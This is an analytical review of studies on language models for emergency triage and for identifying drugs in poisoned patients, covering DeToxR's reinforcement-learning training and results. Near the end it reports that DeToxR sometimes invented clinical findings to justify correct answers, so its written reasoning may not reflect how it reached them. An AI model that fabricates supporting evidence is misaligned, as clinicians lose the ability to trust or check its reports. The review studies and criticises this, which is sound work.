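Four recent tests used real patients from four health systems. Most report a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like ordinary kappa but counts large errors more heavily. With the usual quadratic weights, an error of one level counts 1, an error of two levels counts 4, and rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16.

| Place | Patients | Models | Who set the correct level | Weighted kappa |
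|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki | 39,375 | Seven chat models | Emergency doctors on duty | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Germany | 16,107 | Sixteen models | Triage nurses on duty | 0.18 to 0.75 |
| Hong Kong | 236 | DeepSeek-V3, alone and with retrieval | Senior nurses reading the notes | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Lille | 657 | A small fine-tuned French model | Senior doctors reading transcripts | 0.80 |

In Thessaloniki, exact agreement with the doctors ranged from 34% for Grok to 59% for DeepSeek. The best figure in the abstract is 61.7%, which does not match the results table. DeepSeek also gave the most unusable answers, such as clinics that do not exist, and the researchers left those 3,794 cases out of its score. Counting them as failures would lower its agreement to about 54%.

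All seven models leaned towards over-triage on average, but the paper gives no under-triage percentages, and averages can hide under-triage. GPT-5 in its instant mode had the smallest average lean, at 0.15 of a level, because its errors in both directions partly cancelled out, but it had the worst kappa. It also predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted. The models were much better at identifying the affected organ than at judging how much danger a patient was in. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same clinic as the doctors for 67% of patients, with an F1 score of 0.87 for ophthalmology but only 0.19 for the shock room, where the sickest patients go.

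Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, tested the models on the cases of every adult who walked into one German emergency department over five months. The models agreed substantially with the nurses only when a prompt led them through triage step by step. They were also overconfident. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.36. A model that claimed 90% confidence and was right 54% of the time would have a gap of 0.36. A nurse could therefore not use the stated confidence to decide which suggestions to check. Repeated runs gave substantially different answers in 23% of cases.

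The Hong Kong result is the most encouraging. Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3 the relevant sections of the local triage guideline and a few similar cases from the 3,000 stored visits. Accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. To measure over-triage and under-triage, they grouped the five categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. Over-triage fell from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%, and under-triage went from 1.7% to 1.3%.

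With retrieval, under-triage fell slightly, but the model missed different patients. Without retrieval, it caught all 46 immediate patients and put four urgent ones in the non-urgent group, where the usual wait was about 240 minutes instead of 32. With retrieval, it put no urgent patients in that group but rated three immediate patients as urgent. The increase from none to three missed immediate patients could easily be chance, but it would be worth checking in a larger sample whether similar past cases lead the model to underrate very ill patients.

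The outcome data also favour the retrieval system. Of 130 patients who turned out to need substantial care, it put 124 in the top three categories, the plain model 122 and the nurses on duty 117. Of the other 96 patients, the retrieval system correctly put 77 in the lower categories, the plain model 66 and the nurses 78. None of the three methods rated any of the 13 patients with a life-threatening course as non-urgent, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about 20%.

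The Lille study looks strongest on its reported results. Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, fine-tuned FlauBERT, a small French language model, and fed its output into a conventional classifier. The combined system assigned the same urgency level as the doctors on the six-level French scale in 90% of cases. It under-triaged 4.6% and over-triaged 5.4%.

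The same paper reports perfect accuracy on the 526 training patients and about 50% on the other 131. Together, that gives 591 or 592 correct out of 657, which is 90%, so the headline figure seems to mix patients the model had memorised with patients it had not seen. If all the errors were among the 131 unseen patients, about 23% of them were under-triaged and about 27% were over-triaged.

Fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded the sample, which covered 0.9% of the department's visits and included only four patients at the most urgent level. Lansiaux describes the overfitting and selection bias as severe and advises against using the model yet.

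The paper's comparison with nurses is also unreliable. It reports that the nurses matched the doctors in 30% of cases and came within one level in only half, which would mean that they sorted patients hardly better than chance. But elsewhere it reports that nurses and doctors differed by more than one level in just 47 of the 657 cases, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Why the scores disagree

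Two of these tests used DeepSeek, in slightly different versions. On its own, it chose the same urgency level as the human raters in 59% of cases in Thessaloniki and 54% in Hong Kong, yet its weighted kappa was 0.47 in Thessaloniki and 0.80 in Hong Kong. Much of the difference in kappa probably comes from case mix. In Hong Kong, Wong and Wong deliberately included extra patients from the rarer categories, so 19% of their test patients were in the two most urgent ones. Weighted kappa compares a model's errors with those expected by chance. When patients are spread across the whole scale, chance would produce larger errors, so the same number of one-level errors gives a higher kappa.

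Case mix can also inflate plain accuracy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% on 50 vignettes, half of which described patients who needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The same program would score only 5% in a clinic where one patient in twenty is an emergency.

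A model's measured accuracy also depends on which cases it is tested on and how their correct urgency levels were set. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same plain prompt on three sets of cases. The model matched the assigned level in 79% of the practice cases in the ESI handbook, 52% of Korean records that experts had re-rated, and 57% of 1,000 American records with the levels that nurses had given on the day. The handbook cases are complete and were written to illustrate a rule, and GPT-4o may have seen them in training, so scores on vignettes are a poor guide to how a model will do with real triage notes.

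Prompts have a large effect that varies from place to place. Benning and colleagues found that a stepwise prompt helped more than a bigger or different model. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason from detailed guidelines, accuracy rose from 79% to 81% on the handbook cases but fell from 57% to 51% on the American records. One explanation is that the prompt brought the model closer to the rules, and the American nurses did not always follow them. The German nurses used structured decision-support software, so the urgency levels they assigned may already have been closer to the rules.

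Showing the model similar past cases helped on both sets of hospital records. With 40 such cases, GPT-4o reached 68% on the American records. As with fine-tuning, the examples probably pass on the hospital's habitual mistakes to the model.

### Missing data

Triage records often lack a temperature or blood pressure, so Lee and colleagues included incomplete records in their American test set. They trained conventional statistical programs on patients from earlier years and tested them on later patients. In Korea, they trained the programs on patients from one hospital and tested them on patients from another. They concluded in 2025 that language models performed better than the conventional methods under these conditions.

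The evidence that GPT-4o outperforms older methods is weaker than it first looked. In the 2025 paper, XGBoost, a widely used conventional method, got 21% of the American records right. In 2026, after the researchers tuned it properly, it got 59%, slightly more than GPT-4o with a plain prompt. BioBERT, a much older and smaller language model, combined with a simple classifier, got 68%, the same as GPT-4o with 40 examples.

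The conventional methods fell behind when they were tested at the second Korean hospital. XGBoost got 35% right and BioBERT 48%, while GPT-4o with examples got 72%. (The error rates that the paper lists for GPT-4o add up to 39%, which would leave 61% right, but that is still a clear lead.) The conventional methods were trained on only 689 patients, so GPT-4o might not have the same advantage at a hospital with a long archive. The scores also combine complete and incomplete records, so they don't show how quickly each method gets worse as more measurements go missing.

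### Equal accuracy, unequal danger

In an invented example, two models each rate 1,000 patients, of whom 150 belong at level 2, 500 at level 3 and 350 at level 4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 patients rated correctly | 140 | 60 |
| Level 3 patients rated correctly | 330 | 330 |
| Level 4 patients rated correctly | 230 | 310 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Rated too urgent | 270 | 60 |
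| Not rated urgent enough | 30 | 240 |

Each model assigns 700 patients the correct level, but Model A under-triages 3% of patients and Model B 24%. Among the 150 level 2 patients, Model A misses 10 and Model B misses 90. However, if 150 of Model A's 270 over-triaged patients are level 3 patients moved up to level 2, its level 2 queue holds 290 people. Fewer than half of them belong there, and the sickest may wait behind less urgent patients. Weighted kappa doesn't settle which model is better, because squaring the errors makes over-triage and under-triage of the same size count equally.

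On the 1,000 American records, GPT-4o with a plain prompt got 56.8% right and under-triaged 31.8%. With 40 fixed examples in the prompt, it got 56.3% right and under-triaged 20.3%. The examples barely changed accuracy, but with them the model rated about 115 fewer patients too low and 120 more too high.

Two Google models show the same trade-off in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, which used 1,057 real triage conversations from three Korean hospitals and excluded the two most urgent levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, 73.8%, and correctly identified 88.9% of the less urgent patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 23.3% of the less urgent patients but 90.9% of the more urgent ones. The other published rates imply that Pro's accuracy was about 72% and that Flash identified only about 68% of the more urgent patients, so Flash missed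 more than three times as many of them as Pro did.

Wong and Wong gave 5 penalty points for rating a patient with a life-threatening course as non-urgent, 2 for giving the same rating to a patient who needed substantial care, and 1 for over-triaging a patient who needed neither. Per 100 patients, the retrieval system scored 13.7, the nurses 19.5 and the plain model 20.3. The retrieval system would score best under any sensible weights, because it made the fewest dangerous errors and almost the fewest harmless ones. The order of the other two depends on the weights, and raising the 2 points to 3 would put the plain model ahead of the nurses.

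### Changing only the patient's description

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model rates the same illness differently in different people. They took about 190 patients from public American records and wrote 12 versions of each, changing only the sex and race. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Five of the seven models favoured some groups to a statistically significant degree. The exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

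Studies of human triage usually find the opposite pattern, with Black and Hispanic patients receiving less urgent levels than white patients. Lee and colleagues suspect that companies overcorrected when they trained their models to avoid offence, but did not test this. They also write that white men were the least favoured group across all models, but in their table white men came last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven. Asking the models to reason before answering narrowed most of the gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between Native Hawaiian women and white men fell to about a quarter of a level.

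*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to insurance, housing, crowding and other circumstances. The researchers added one phrase at a time to the records of 352 children and told ten open models to ignore anything that did not bear on the illness. They dropped one model because its answers varied too much between identical runs. Among the other nine, the added phrase changed the urgency level in 5% to 41% of cases. Neither size nor medical training made models less likely to change the level. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, did worst, and a small Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 117,000 triage cases did best.

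Some of these shifts are probably just instability. Before fine-tuning, the small Qwen model changed its level in 19% of cases when the added phrase said only that the patient spoke English. A model that gave everyone level 3 would also have passed the test perfectly, so the researchers checked that the fine-tuned model still reacted to real danger, and it rated every child as more urgent when a seizure was added to the case. They also ran an outside check on 245 handbook cases, but the training data includes the same number of handbook cases with the same description, so the model may have already seen them in training.

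When the researchers added that the patient had an active substance-use disorder, the original Qwen model gave a less urgent level in 20% of cases, compared with 11% when they added "no substance-use history". After fine-tuning the effect reversed, and mentioning the disorder raised the urgency more often than it lowered it. Many notes about overdoses mention drug use, so a model that treats it as a reason for less urgency would be dangerous for those patients.

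### Poisoned patients

No published study appears to report separately how well a language model triages poisoned patients. Results for emergency patients in general are a poor substitute, because they mostly reflect how well a model recognises patients who look ill. The three-year-old with the paracetamol syrup could have taken a dangerous dose and still arrive with a normal pulse, a normal temperature and a note that she was playing. To rate her correctly, a model has to give the words "possible paracetamol ingestion" more weight than everything else in the record and treat the unknown dose as a reason for concern.

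A model may also have to revise its assessment as a patient reveals more. A teenager who has taken an overdose might come in vomiting and mention the tablets only when the nurse asks a third question. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations that unfold in stages, and found that they relied too heavily on the main symptom and did not properly take other evidence into account. If that holds for overdoses, a model could keep treating the case as a stomach upset even after the teenager mentions the tablets.

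Such failures would be hard to detect in the usual datasets. In *Accuracy of dispatch and prehospital triage performance in poisonings*, a study of ambulance calls in northern Finland, 658 of 67,747 patients (about 1%) had been poisoned. If the share is similar among hospital arrivals, a model could under-triage every poisoned patient and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, the Thessaloniki records would contain roughly 400 poisonings, enough for a separate result. But the hospital's list of 15 destinations had no toxicology clinic, so these patients were presumably spread among internal medicine, paediatrics, psychiatry and the shock room. Aljohani and colleagues excluded children whose main problem was behavioural, which probably removed many deliberate overdoses by teenagers.

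Human performance gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The Finnish dispatchers, working by telephone without a language model, recognised 526 of the 658 poisonings, or 80%. They also coded 708 other calls as poisonings, so fewer than half of their poisoning codes were right. About a third of the poisoned patients they sent a priority ambulance to did not need admission.

Choosing a fair standard is also harder for these patients. Wong and Wong's outcome tiers would class a child who received intravenous acetylcysteine as needing substantial care, which seems right. They would class a child whom doctors watched for some hours and sent home without treatment as low-risk, and an urgent rating for that child would count as over-triage. Yet a child who might have taken a fatal dose needs urgent assessment, even if she turns out not to have taken one. A fair test would compare the model's rating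 with one that toxicologists set using only what was known on arrival.

### Trials on live patients

No randomised trial appears to have compared patient outcomes when emergency nurses work with and without a language model's suggested triage level. The closest study is *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a prospective observational study of children in March and April 2025 that compared ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with nurses and doctors. The researchers used the models through their ordinary websites, which was too slow for emergency use. They recommend building such tools into the existing ESI process rather than running them as a separate system.

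Past records cannot show how a nurse would respond to a suggestion. A nurse who had rated the girl with the syrup as level 2 might change it to a less urgent level if the computer confidently suggested 4, and a suggestion might prompt a tired nurse who had rated her as 4 to look again. The Hong Kong system takes about a minute per case, which could be acceptable for a second check while the patient waits but would considerably lengthen a triage that lasts only a few minutes. Companies have also replaced many of the models in these studies, and current ones may well score higher on the same records. Whether patients would then be safer depends on how often nurses accept a wrong level, which nobody has measured in a working department.

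## Can a language model work out what a poisoned patient has taken?

Even a correct triage level doesn't show which poison the patient has taken. Usually someone can name it, but the poison is hard to identify when the patient is unconscious, confused or unwilling to talk, and harder when several drugs are acting at once.

### How far to trust the patient's account

Zellner, Eyer and colleagues (2024), in *Recreational Drug Overdose*, studied 872 admissions for recreational drug poisoning to a Munich toxicology unit between October 2014 and December 2022. A quarter of the patients arrived in a coma. The researchers compared the first doctor's admission report with a laboratory analysis of the patient's urine. The report drew on information from the patient, relatives and ambulance crews, and on the doctor's own impression. It typically named one class of drug, but the urine typically contained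 three.

| Drug class | Reports that named it | Urine samples that contained it | Share of the positive samples where the report had named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepines and similar sedatives | 181 | 467 | 37% |
| Pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain | 131 | 387 | 30% |
| Cannabis | 86 | 329 | 21% |
| Opiates, such as heroin | 162 | 252 | 50% |
| Methadone | 109 | 194 | 49% |
| Cathinones and related synthetic stimulants | 92 | 70 | 54% |

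The last column follows from the predictive values in the paper. Most of the errors were omissions. Urine tests confirmed 96% of the reported benzodiazepines, but the reports missed benzodiazepines in almost two thirds of the patients who had them in their urine. Some patients probably mentioned only the drug they blamed for the overdose. For the newer synthetic drugs, the main error was reporting a drug that the laboratory didn't find. The laboratory confirmed only 41% of the reported cathinones, probably because buyers often didn't know what they had bought.

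Studies elsewhere also found large gaps between patients' accounts and laboratory results. *Accuracy of Patient‐Reported Exposure to New Psychoactive Substances and Other Illicit Drugs* (Nijmeijer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 2,044 visits to Australian emergency departments, using blood tests. They matched completely in 14% of visits, and in 74.5% the laboratory found more drugs than the patient had reported. A German review, *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine*, cites a Finnish study of 51 poisoned patients in which 27% gave an account of the drugs and amounts that agreed with laboratory results.

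Patients' accounts can be much better than this. *Demographic and clinical profiles of drug-induced psychosis*, a 2026 study of German patients, found that self-report identified more than 87% of the cases involving opiates, stimulants, cannabis or alcohol, but only 32% of those involving sedatives.

Some patients are honest but wrong about what they took, because dealers mix other drugs into what they sell. Culbreth, Brent and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Between Self-Reported Drugs and Blood Toxicology Results*, found the opioid fentanyl in the blood of 72% of American overdose patients who reported taking only cocaine. A program cannot detect the fentanyl from such a patient's account, but it could learn from past laboratory results how often cocaine in the patient's city contains it.

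Laboratory tests could identify what a patient has taken if they were faster. The paracetamol test is quick, but rapid urine tests for other drugs cover a limited range, and accurate methods often need a specialised laboratory. Chary, Boyer and Burns (2021), in *Diagnosis of Acute Poisoning Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an opioid can slow a patient's breathing within minutes, while its breakdown products take hours to appear in urine. Blood test results for opioids and sedatives can take days or weeks. In Munich the median stay was 19 hours, and detailed results often came after doctors had finished treatment.

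Doctors therefore treat the signs they see, and they do it fairly well. Of the 89 Munich patients who received naloxone, 78 had an opioid in their urine. A model would have to add to this, presumably by pointing to drugs that the signs do not reveal.

### Programs that came before language models

Several programs for identifying what a poisoned patient has taken predate the language model DeToxR. They used coded signs rather than written notes, and none was a language model.

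Chary, Boyer and Burns built a probabilistic logic network, which is a set of if-then rules, each with a probability. Three medical toxicologists agreed on 34 rules about signs a doctor can observe at the bedside. Under one rule, an agitated patient is four times as likely to have taken a stimulant as to have serotonin toxicity, an overstimulation that some antidepressants can cause. The program combines the rules and picks the most likely of six toxidromes. Doctors can read and correct every rule, but the numbers are partly guesses. The experts chose the factor of four to match their clinical intuition, and nobody knows whether it is right.

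The researchers tested the program on invented cases with five signs each. In the easiest cases, all five signs belonged to one toxidrome, and in the hardest, two of the five came from a different one. They generated 300 cases and dropped 18 that their two human raters could not settle. On the easiest cases, the program's kappa with the intended answer was 0.86 and the toxicologists' was 0.99. On the middle group, the program's was 0.56 and the toxicologists' was 0.78. On the hardest cases they did about equally badly, at 0.29 for the program and 0.27 for the toxicologists, although the abstract describes the program as worse. When two of the five signs come from another toxidrome, the signs may not be enough to identify the intended one, and a patient who has taken several drugs is likely to have such a mixture.

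*Classification of acute poisoning exposures with machine learning models* (2022) describes four conventional machine-learning programs that used symptoms to tell eight drugs apart in 201,031 cases from the National Poison Data System (NPDS). The drugs included paracetamol, aspirin, lithium and sulfonylureas, which are diabetes drugs that lower blood sugar. Accuracy was 77% to 80%. In 2023 Mehrpour, Hoyte and colleagues reached 83% on the same cases with neural networks. The networks recognised lithium almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 99%, although lithium had not been among the three best-recognised drugs a year earlier. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers prepared the data.

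These scores probably overstate how well the programs would identify an unknown poison. Every patient had taken exactly one of the eight drugs, so a program only had to choose from a short list that always contained the answer. The specialists who coded the symptoms also usually knew the drug already. A specialist who hears that a child has swallowed a sulfonylurea asks about blood sugar, and the low reading in the record then helps the program identify the drug. With an unidentified tablet, perhaps nobody would have thought to measure it.

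### ToxNet

*Decision Support for Intoxication Prediction Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Burwinkel, Keicher and colleagues, 2020) describes ToxNet, a system meant to use more of what a poison centre knows about a caller. ToxNet links each patient to earlier patients who match on sex, age group, type of cause, route into the body, year and day of the week. A neural network then interprets the patient's symptoms using the linked cases, and learns how much weight to give each one. A second branch of the network compares the symptoms with lists from the toxicology literature. A program that used those lists by themselves, picking the poison with the most matching symptoms, scored only 0.20.

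*ToxNet* (2022), a later and larger study, reports in its abstract that the system was trained on data from 781,278 calls, but that is the size of the whole Munich database. The first version used 8,995 cases, each with a single known poison from a list of ten, and the second used 36,033 cases and 28 classes of poison. The micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy here because each patient had exactly one poison, was 0.66 for ten poisons and 0.27 for 28 classes. Alcohol accounted for 2,890 of the 8,995 cases, so a program that always answered "alcohol" would have scored 0.32 on the first test.

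ToxNet still classified more cases correctly than the doctors. In the first study, ten doctors from the Munich toxicology department, some of them still in training, classified the same 25 cases. ToxNet got 15 right and the best two doctors got 12 each. ToxNet and all ten doctors got the same six cases wrong. In the second study, ToxNet got 19 of 50 right, against 13 for the best doctors. But the doctors saw only the coded symptoms and background data, and sometimes the only symptom was drowsiness.

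Two further weaknesses limit ToxNet's usefulness at the bedside. The poison recorded as correct was the one the caller had reported, without laboratory confirmation. ToxNet can also name only one poison per patient, but only 22% of the drug patients in the Munich toxicology unit had a single class of drug in their urine. Its F1 score for paracetamol was 0.23 in the first study, which is unsurprising because paracetamol causes few early symptoms.

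### What DeToxR reads and what it must answer

In March 2026 several of the researchers who built ToxNet released DeToxR, described in *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology*. DeToxR is a language model, so it can use the ambulance crew's account as well as the pulse rate, and it can name several drugs at once.

The data came from 870 cases at one Munich hospital between 2014 and 2022. These are almost certainly the patients Zellner and colleagues described, since the hospital, years and median age are the same and the counts for each drug differ by three at most. For each patient, the model predicts whether each of 14 drug classes is present, and its answers are checked against the laboratory result. The most common classes were benzodiazepines and similar sedatives (465 cases), pregabalin (384), cannabis (329) and opiates (251). The least common were LSD (9) and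 ketamine (4). Patients had an average of 2.7 classes in their urine.

A computer program first turns each record into one piece of text. It writes the age, sex and vital signs as labelled lines, with "N/A" for missing measurements, and marks findings such as coma or seizures as true or false. It copies the doctor's notes on the background to the admission, the physical examination and the heart tracing word for word, then lists any drugs that the patient or anyone else named. The text for an invented patient might contain a slow pulse, "coma on admission: true", a note about pinpoint pupils, a sentence about a friend who found the patient in a station toilet, and a list containing only "heroin".

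The model must write out its reasoning, then give its 14 answers in a fixed format that a computer can check. The researchers started from Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model with about four billion parameters. It fits on a single graphics processor and took about nine seconds per patient, so a hospital could run such a model locally.

### How the training works

The researchers used half of the cases for training, a fifth for choosing between versions of the model and the remaining 30%, about 260 cases, for the final test. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Their particular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It works like this:

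1. The model reads one case and writes three separate answers. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A program compares each answer with the laboratory result and gives it an F1 score between 0 and 1.
3. The program adds up to one point for form: 0.25 for a reasoning section, 0.25 for a valid block of answers and 0.5 if the block covers all 14 classes.
4. It compares each total with the average of the three, then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.
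5. The cycle repeats with other cases for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers tested a copy of the model every 500 steps on the cases they had set aside for choosing between versions, and kept the best copy.

The adjustments change only a small set of added parameters and leave the original four billion unchanged. This technique, called LoRA, saves memory and computing time. Nobody has to write example answers with good clinical reasoning, which would take toxicologists a lot of time. But the program scores only the 14 answers and the format, so it doesn't check whether the reasoning is true.

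Suppose that the laboratory found opiates, benzodiazepines and pregabalin, and that the model names opiates, benzodiazepines and cannabis. It has two true positives, one false positive (cannabis) and one false negative (pregabalin). The reward uses the F1 formula in its counting form:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives) = 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67

The researchers also tried another score, intersection over union, which divides the number of drugs in both lists by the number in at least one. Here two drugs are in both lists and four are in at least one, so the score is 0.5.

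If the model wrote two other answers for the same patient, the comparison might look like this:

| Answer | F1 | Intersection over union | F1 compared with the group average of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opiates, benzodiazepines, cannabis | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Opiates only | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Opiates, benzodiazepines, pregabalin | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.28 |

If all three answers have the right form, each gets the same extra point, so the comparison doesn't change. The first answer is fairly good, but training would make it slightly less likely because the group contains a better one. If the other two answers had both been "opiates only", the first answer would have been the best of the three, and training would have made it more likely.

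F1 and intersection over union rank answers for any one patient in the same order, but intersection over union gives partly correct answers lower scores. The version trained with intersection over union found 57.5% of the drugs, compared with 63.9% for the version trained with F1.

### Results on the test cases

| Method | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's account, as recorded | 75.3% | 36.1% | 48.8% |
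| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 61.8% | 45.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, a larger untrained model | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| XGBoost, using only the structured data | 65.7% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| A simple neural network, using only the structured data | 72.9% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B after ordinary fine-tuning | 67.3% | 52.3% | 58.9% |
| DeToxR | 63.5% | 63.9% | 63.7% |

Copying down what the patient said gives the highest precision and the lowest recall, as the Munich urine tests suggest it would. The untrained language models were given the patient's list and improved on it only slightly, finding more drugs but also naming more that were absent. DeToxR found almost two thirds of the drugs, and about a third of those it named were absent.

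Most of the 14 answers for any patient are "no", so ordinary fine-tuning biased the model towards "no". Scoring the whole list of answers with F1 instead raised recall from 52% to 64% and lowered precision by four points.

The researchers also report macro-F1, the average of the scores for the 14 drug classes, which gives ketamine as much weight as benzodiazepines. DeToxR scored 59.9% and the patient's account 53.5%, a smaller gap. This average is unstable because the test set can only have held one or two ketamine cases. The confidence interval for DeToxR ran from 50% to 64%.

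The comparison included only small language models that the team could run itself. The same training raised recall in a second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, only from 50.4% to 51.5%, so the strong gain the researchers report for it must have come mostly from precision. Much stronger models exist and could score quite differently on these records. In *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbots on 25 toxicology vignettes. The chatbots got 88% to 96% of the diagnoses right, but a vignette usually contains clues that a real admission note lacks.

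### How much of the score is local knowledge?

A program can raise its F1 score by informed guessing. To get the highest score, it should name any drug whose probability is more than about half of the best F1 it can reach. For a program that can reach 0.64, the threshold is roughly one in three. Benzodiazepines, pregabalin and cannabis were each present in more than a third of these patients, so they passed that threshold even without information about signs or symptoms.

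Simple rules therefore score surprisingly well. A program that named the four most common classes for every patient would score about 49%, the same as the patient's own account. Adding benzodiazepines and pregabalin to whatever each patient reports would score about 59%, based on the counts that Zellner and colleagues published for the whole group. That would match the fine-tuned model and beat every untrained model in the table.

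DeToxR is still about five points better than this rule, so the notes and vital signs seem to help. But much of its 15-point lead over the patient's account could come from patterns in what people in Munich tend to take together. Those patterns are useful to a doctor new to the city, though a hospital could list them on a printed card without using a model.

### One toxicologist and 25 patients

The researchers also asked one toxicologist to name the drugs in 25 randomly chosen test cases. DeToxR had a micro-F1 of 0.644 and the toxicologist 0.473.

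| | Drugs named | Correct | Wrong | Missed, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist | 32 | 22 | 10 | 39 |
| DeToxR | 57 | 38 | 19 | 23 |

DeToxR found 16 more of the drugs present than the toxicologist did, but it also named nine more that were absent. It got the complete list right for six patients and the toxicologist did so for five, so each got the list wrong for most patients. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* stated in its March 2026 abstract that the model had outperformed an expert toxicologist. The revised version calls the comparison preliminary, which is fairer.

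A second toxicologist might have scored quite differently, since the ten doctors in the ToxNet studies varied a lot among themselves. The toxicologist may also not have been trying to list every drug. He or she named 1.3 drugs per patient and found 36% of those present, the same share that patients' own accounts identified across the whole test set. Toxicologists ordinarily try to work out what is making the patient ill, which is often one drug. If this one did so, the scoring would have penalised a sound clinical judgement for not listing everything in the urine. Naming the four most common drug classes for every patient would score about 0.49 on average, slightly more than the toxicologist did, so a high score on this task isn't good evidence of diagnostic skill.

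### Reasoning that supports the right answer with false findings

A doctor who doubts the model's list might want to read its reasoning. The researchers published parts of the reasoning for one patient who had taken opiates, benzodiazepines or similar sedatives, and pregabalin. DeToxR correctly named all three. Some of the reasoning was sound, such as linking small pupils to opiates, but other parts were wrong or had no support in the record. DeToxR described a lactate level of 1.4 as high, though that is normal in the usual units. It also treated the absence of benzodiazepines from the reported list as evidence against them, although reports at that hospital usually missed them.

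The researchers found that the model sometimes invented findings to justify a correct prediction. They recommend treating the reasoning mainly as an internal step that improves the answer, and being cautious about showing it to clinicians. This removes one of the attractions of a language model, because DeToxR's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer, and checking it against the notes takes time that an emergency doctor may not have. A doctor who disagreed with an answer from Chary's logic network could find the rule behind it.

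### A drug in the urine may not be the cause

DeToxR learned to predict urine results, and a positive result shows only that the drug entered the body at some point. Zellner and colleagues warn that drugs the body clears slowly, such as many benzodiazepines, may be over-represented in their data. Gamma-hydroxybutyrate (GHB), a sedative that can cause deep coma, may be under-represented because it disappears within about ten hours. Someone who smoked cannabis at the weekend and collapsed after injecting heroin on Tuesday may test positive for both, and a model that leaves out the cannabis then gets a lower reward.

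Drugs given as treatment can also show up in the urine test. Of the 467 patients who tested positive for benzodiazepines or similar drugs, ambulance crews had already sedated 38, and one of the main sedatives in use was midazolam, a benzodiazepine. This can explain only a small share of the positives. The Australian researchers removed such cases, but the Munich paper doesn't mention doing so.

*Comparison of Self-Reported Drug Use and Adjudicated Causality in Polydrug Overdose Presentations* (Aldy, Abston and colleagues, 2026) describes an American project covering 995 patients with severe opioid or stimulant overdoses at 17 medical centres. A laboratory analysed each patient's blood, and two toxicologists independently judged which substances had contributed to the overdose. A third reviewer or a group discussion settled disagreements. A model trained on judgements like these would learn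 to predict which substances contributed to an overdose, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know. The judgements are still opinions, and they take far more work than a urine test.

### Equal penalties for unequal mistakes

If a patient has taken fentanyl, a benzodiazepine and cannabis, a model that misses only one of them gets an F1 of 0.8, whichever one it misses. Missing the fentanyl could hide why the patient is about to stop breathing, while missing the cannabis would rarely change anything. All 12 Munich patients who arrived in cardiac arrest had an opioid in their urine, and three had cannabis.

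Developers could change this by giving some drugs more weight. If missing an opioid counted as five misses, the first model would get 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.44 and the second would still get 0.8. The weights would be a clinical judgement, like the penalty points that Wong and Wong used for triage errors in Hong Kong. Heavier penalties for missing opioids would also lead the model to name them more often when they were absent. The reported averages do not show how often the present version misses an opioid, a figure that would be more useful to an emergency doctor than the overall F1.

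### Other hospitals and other poisons

All the training and test cases came from one hospital and the same period, but drug use varies by time and place. Cathinones and related stimulants appeared in 17.9% of the Munich patients from 2014 to 2016, but in only 2.8% from 2017 to 2022, after Germany banned many of them. A model trained on the whole period may predict them too often today. The researchers could have tested for this by training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones. The problem would be worse abroad. Fentanyl and tramadol together appeared in only 67 of the 870 cases, so a model trained on the Munich cases would probably underestimate the chance of fentanyl in an American patient who reports taking cocaine.

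The training and test data may also overlap somewhat. Zellner and colleagues counted repeat visits by the same person as separate cases, and the description of DeToxR mentions no step to keep each person's visits in the same set. If a patient came in twice with the same drugs and a similar history, the model might have been trained on one visit and tested on the other. The number of such pairs is unclear.

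The list of 14 classes leaves out paracetamol, antidepressants and heart medicines, partly because the Munich patients had taken drugs recreationally and the researchers excluded anyone whose poisoning was related to self-harm. The youngest patients were 14. DeToxR therefore can't help with the three-year-old with the syrup, and it could mislead a doctor treating a teenager after a deliberate overdose. If she had taken paracetamol with her mother's sleeping pills, the model's best possible answer would be "benzodiazepines and similar sedatives" and "no" for the other 13 classes. A hurried doctor could take that for a complete list. The doctor should order the paracetamol test whatever the model's answer.

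## Can a language model help choose an antidote or treatment?

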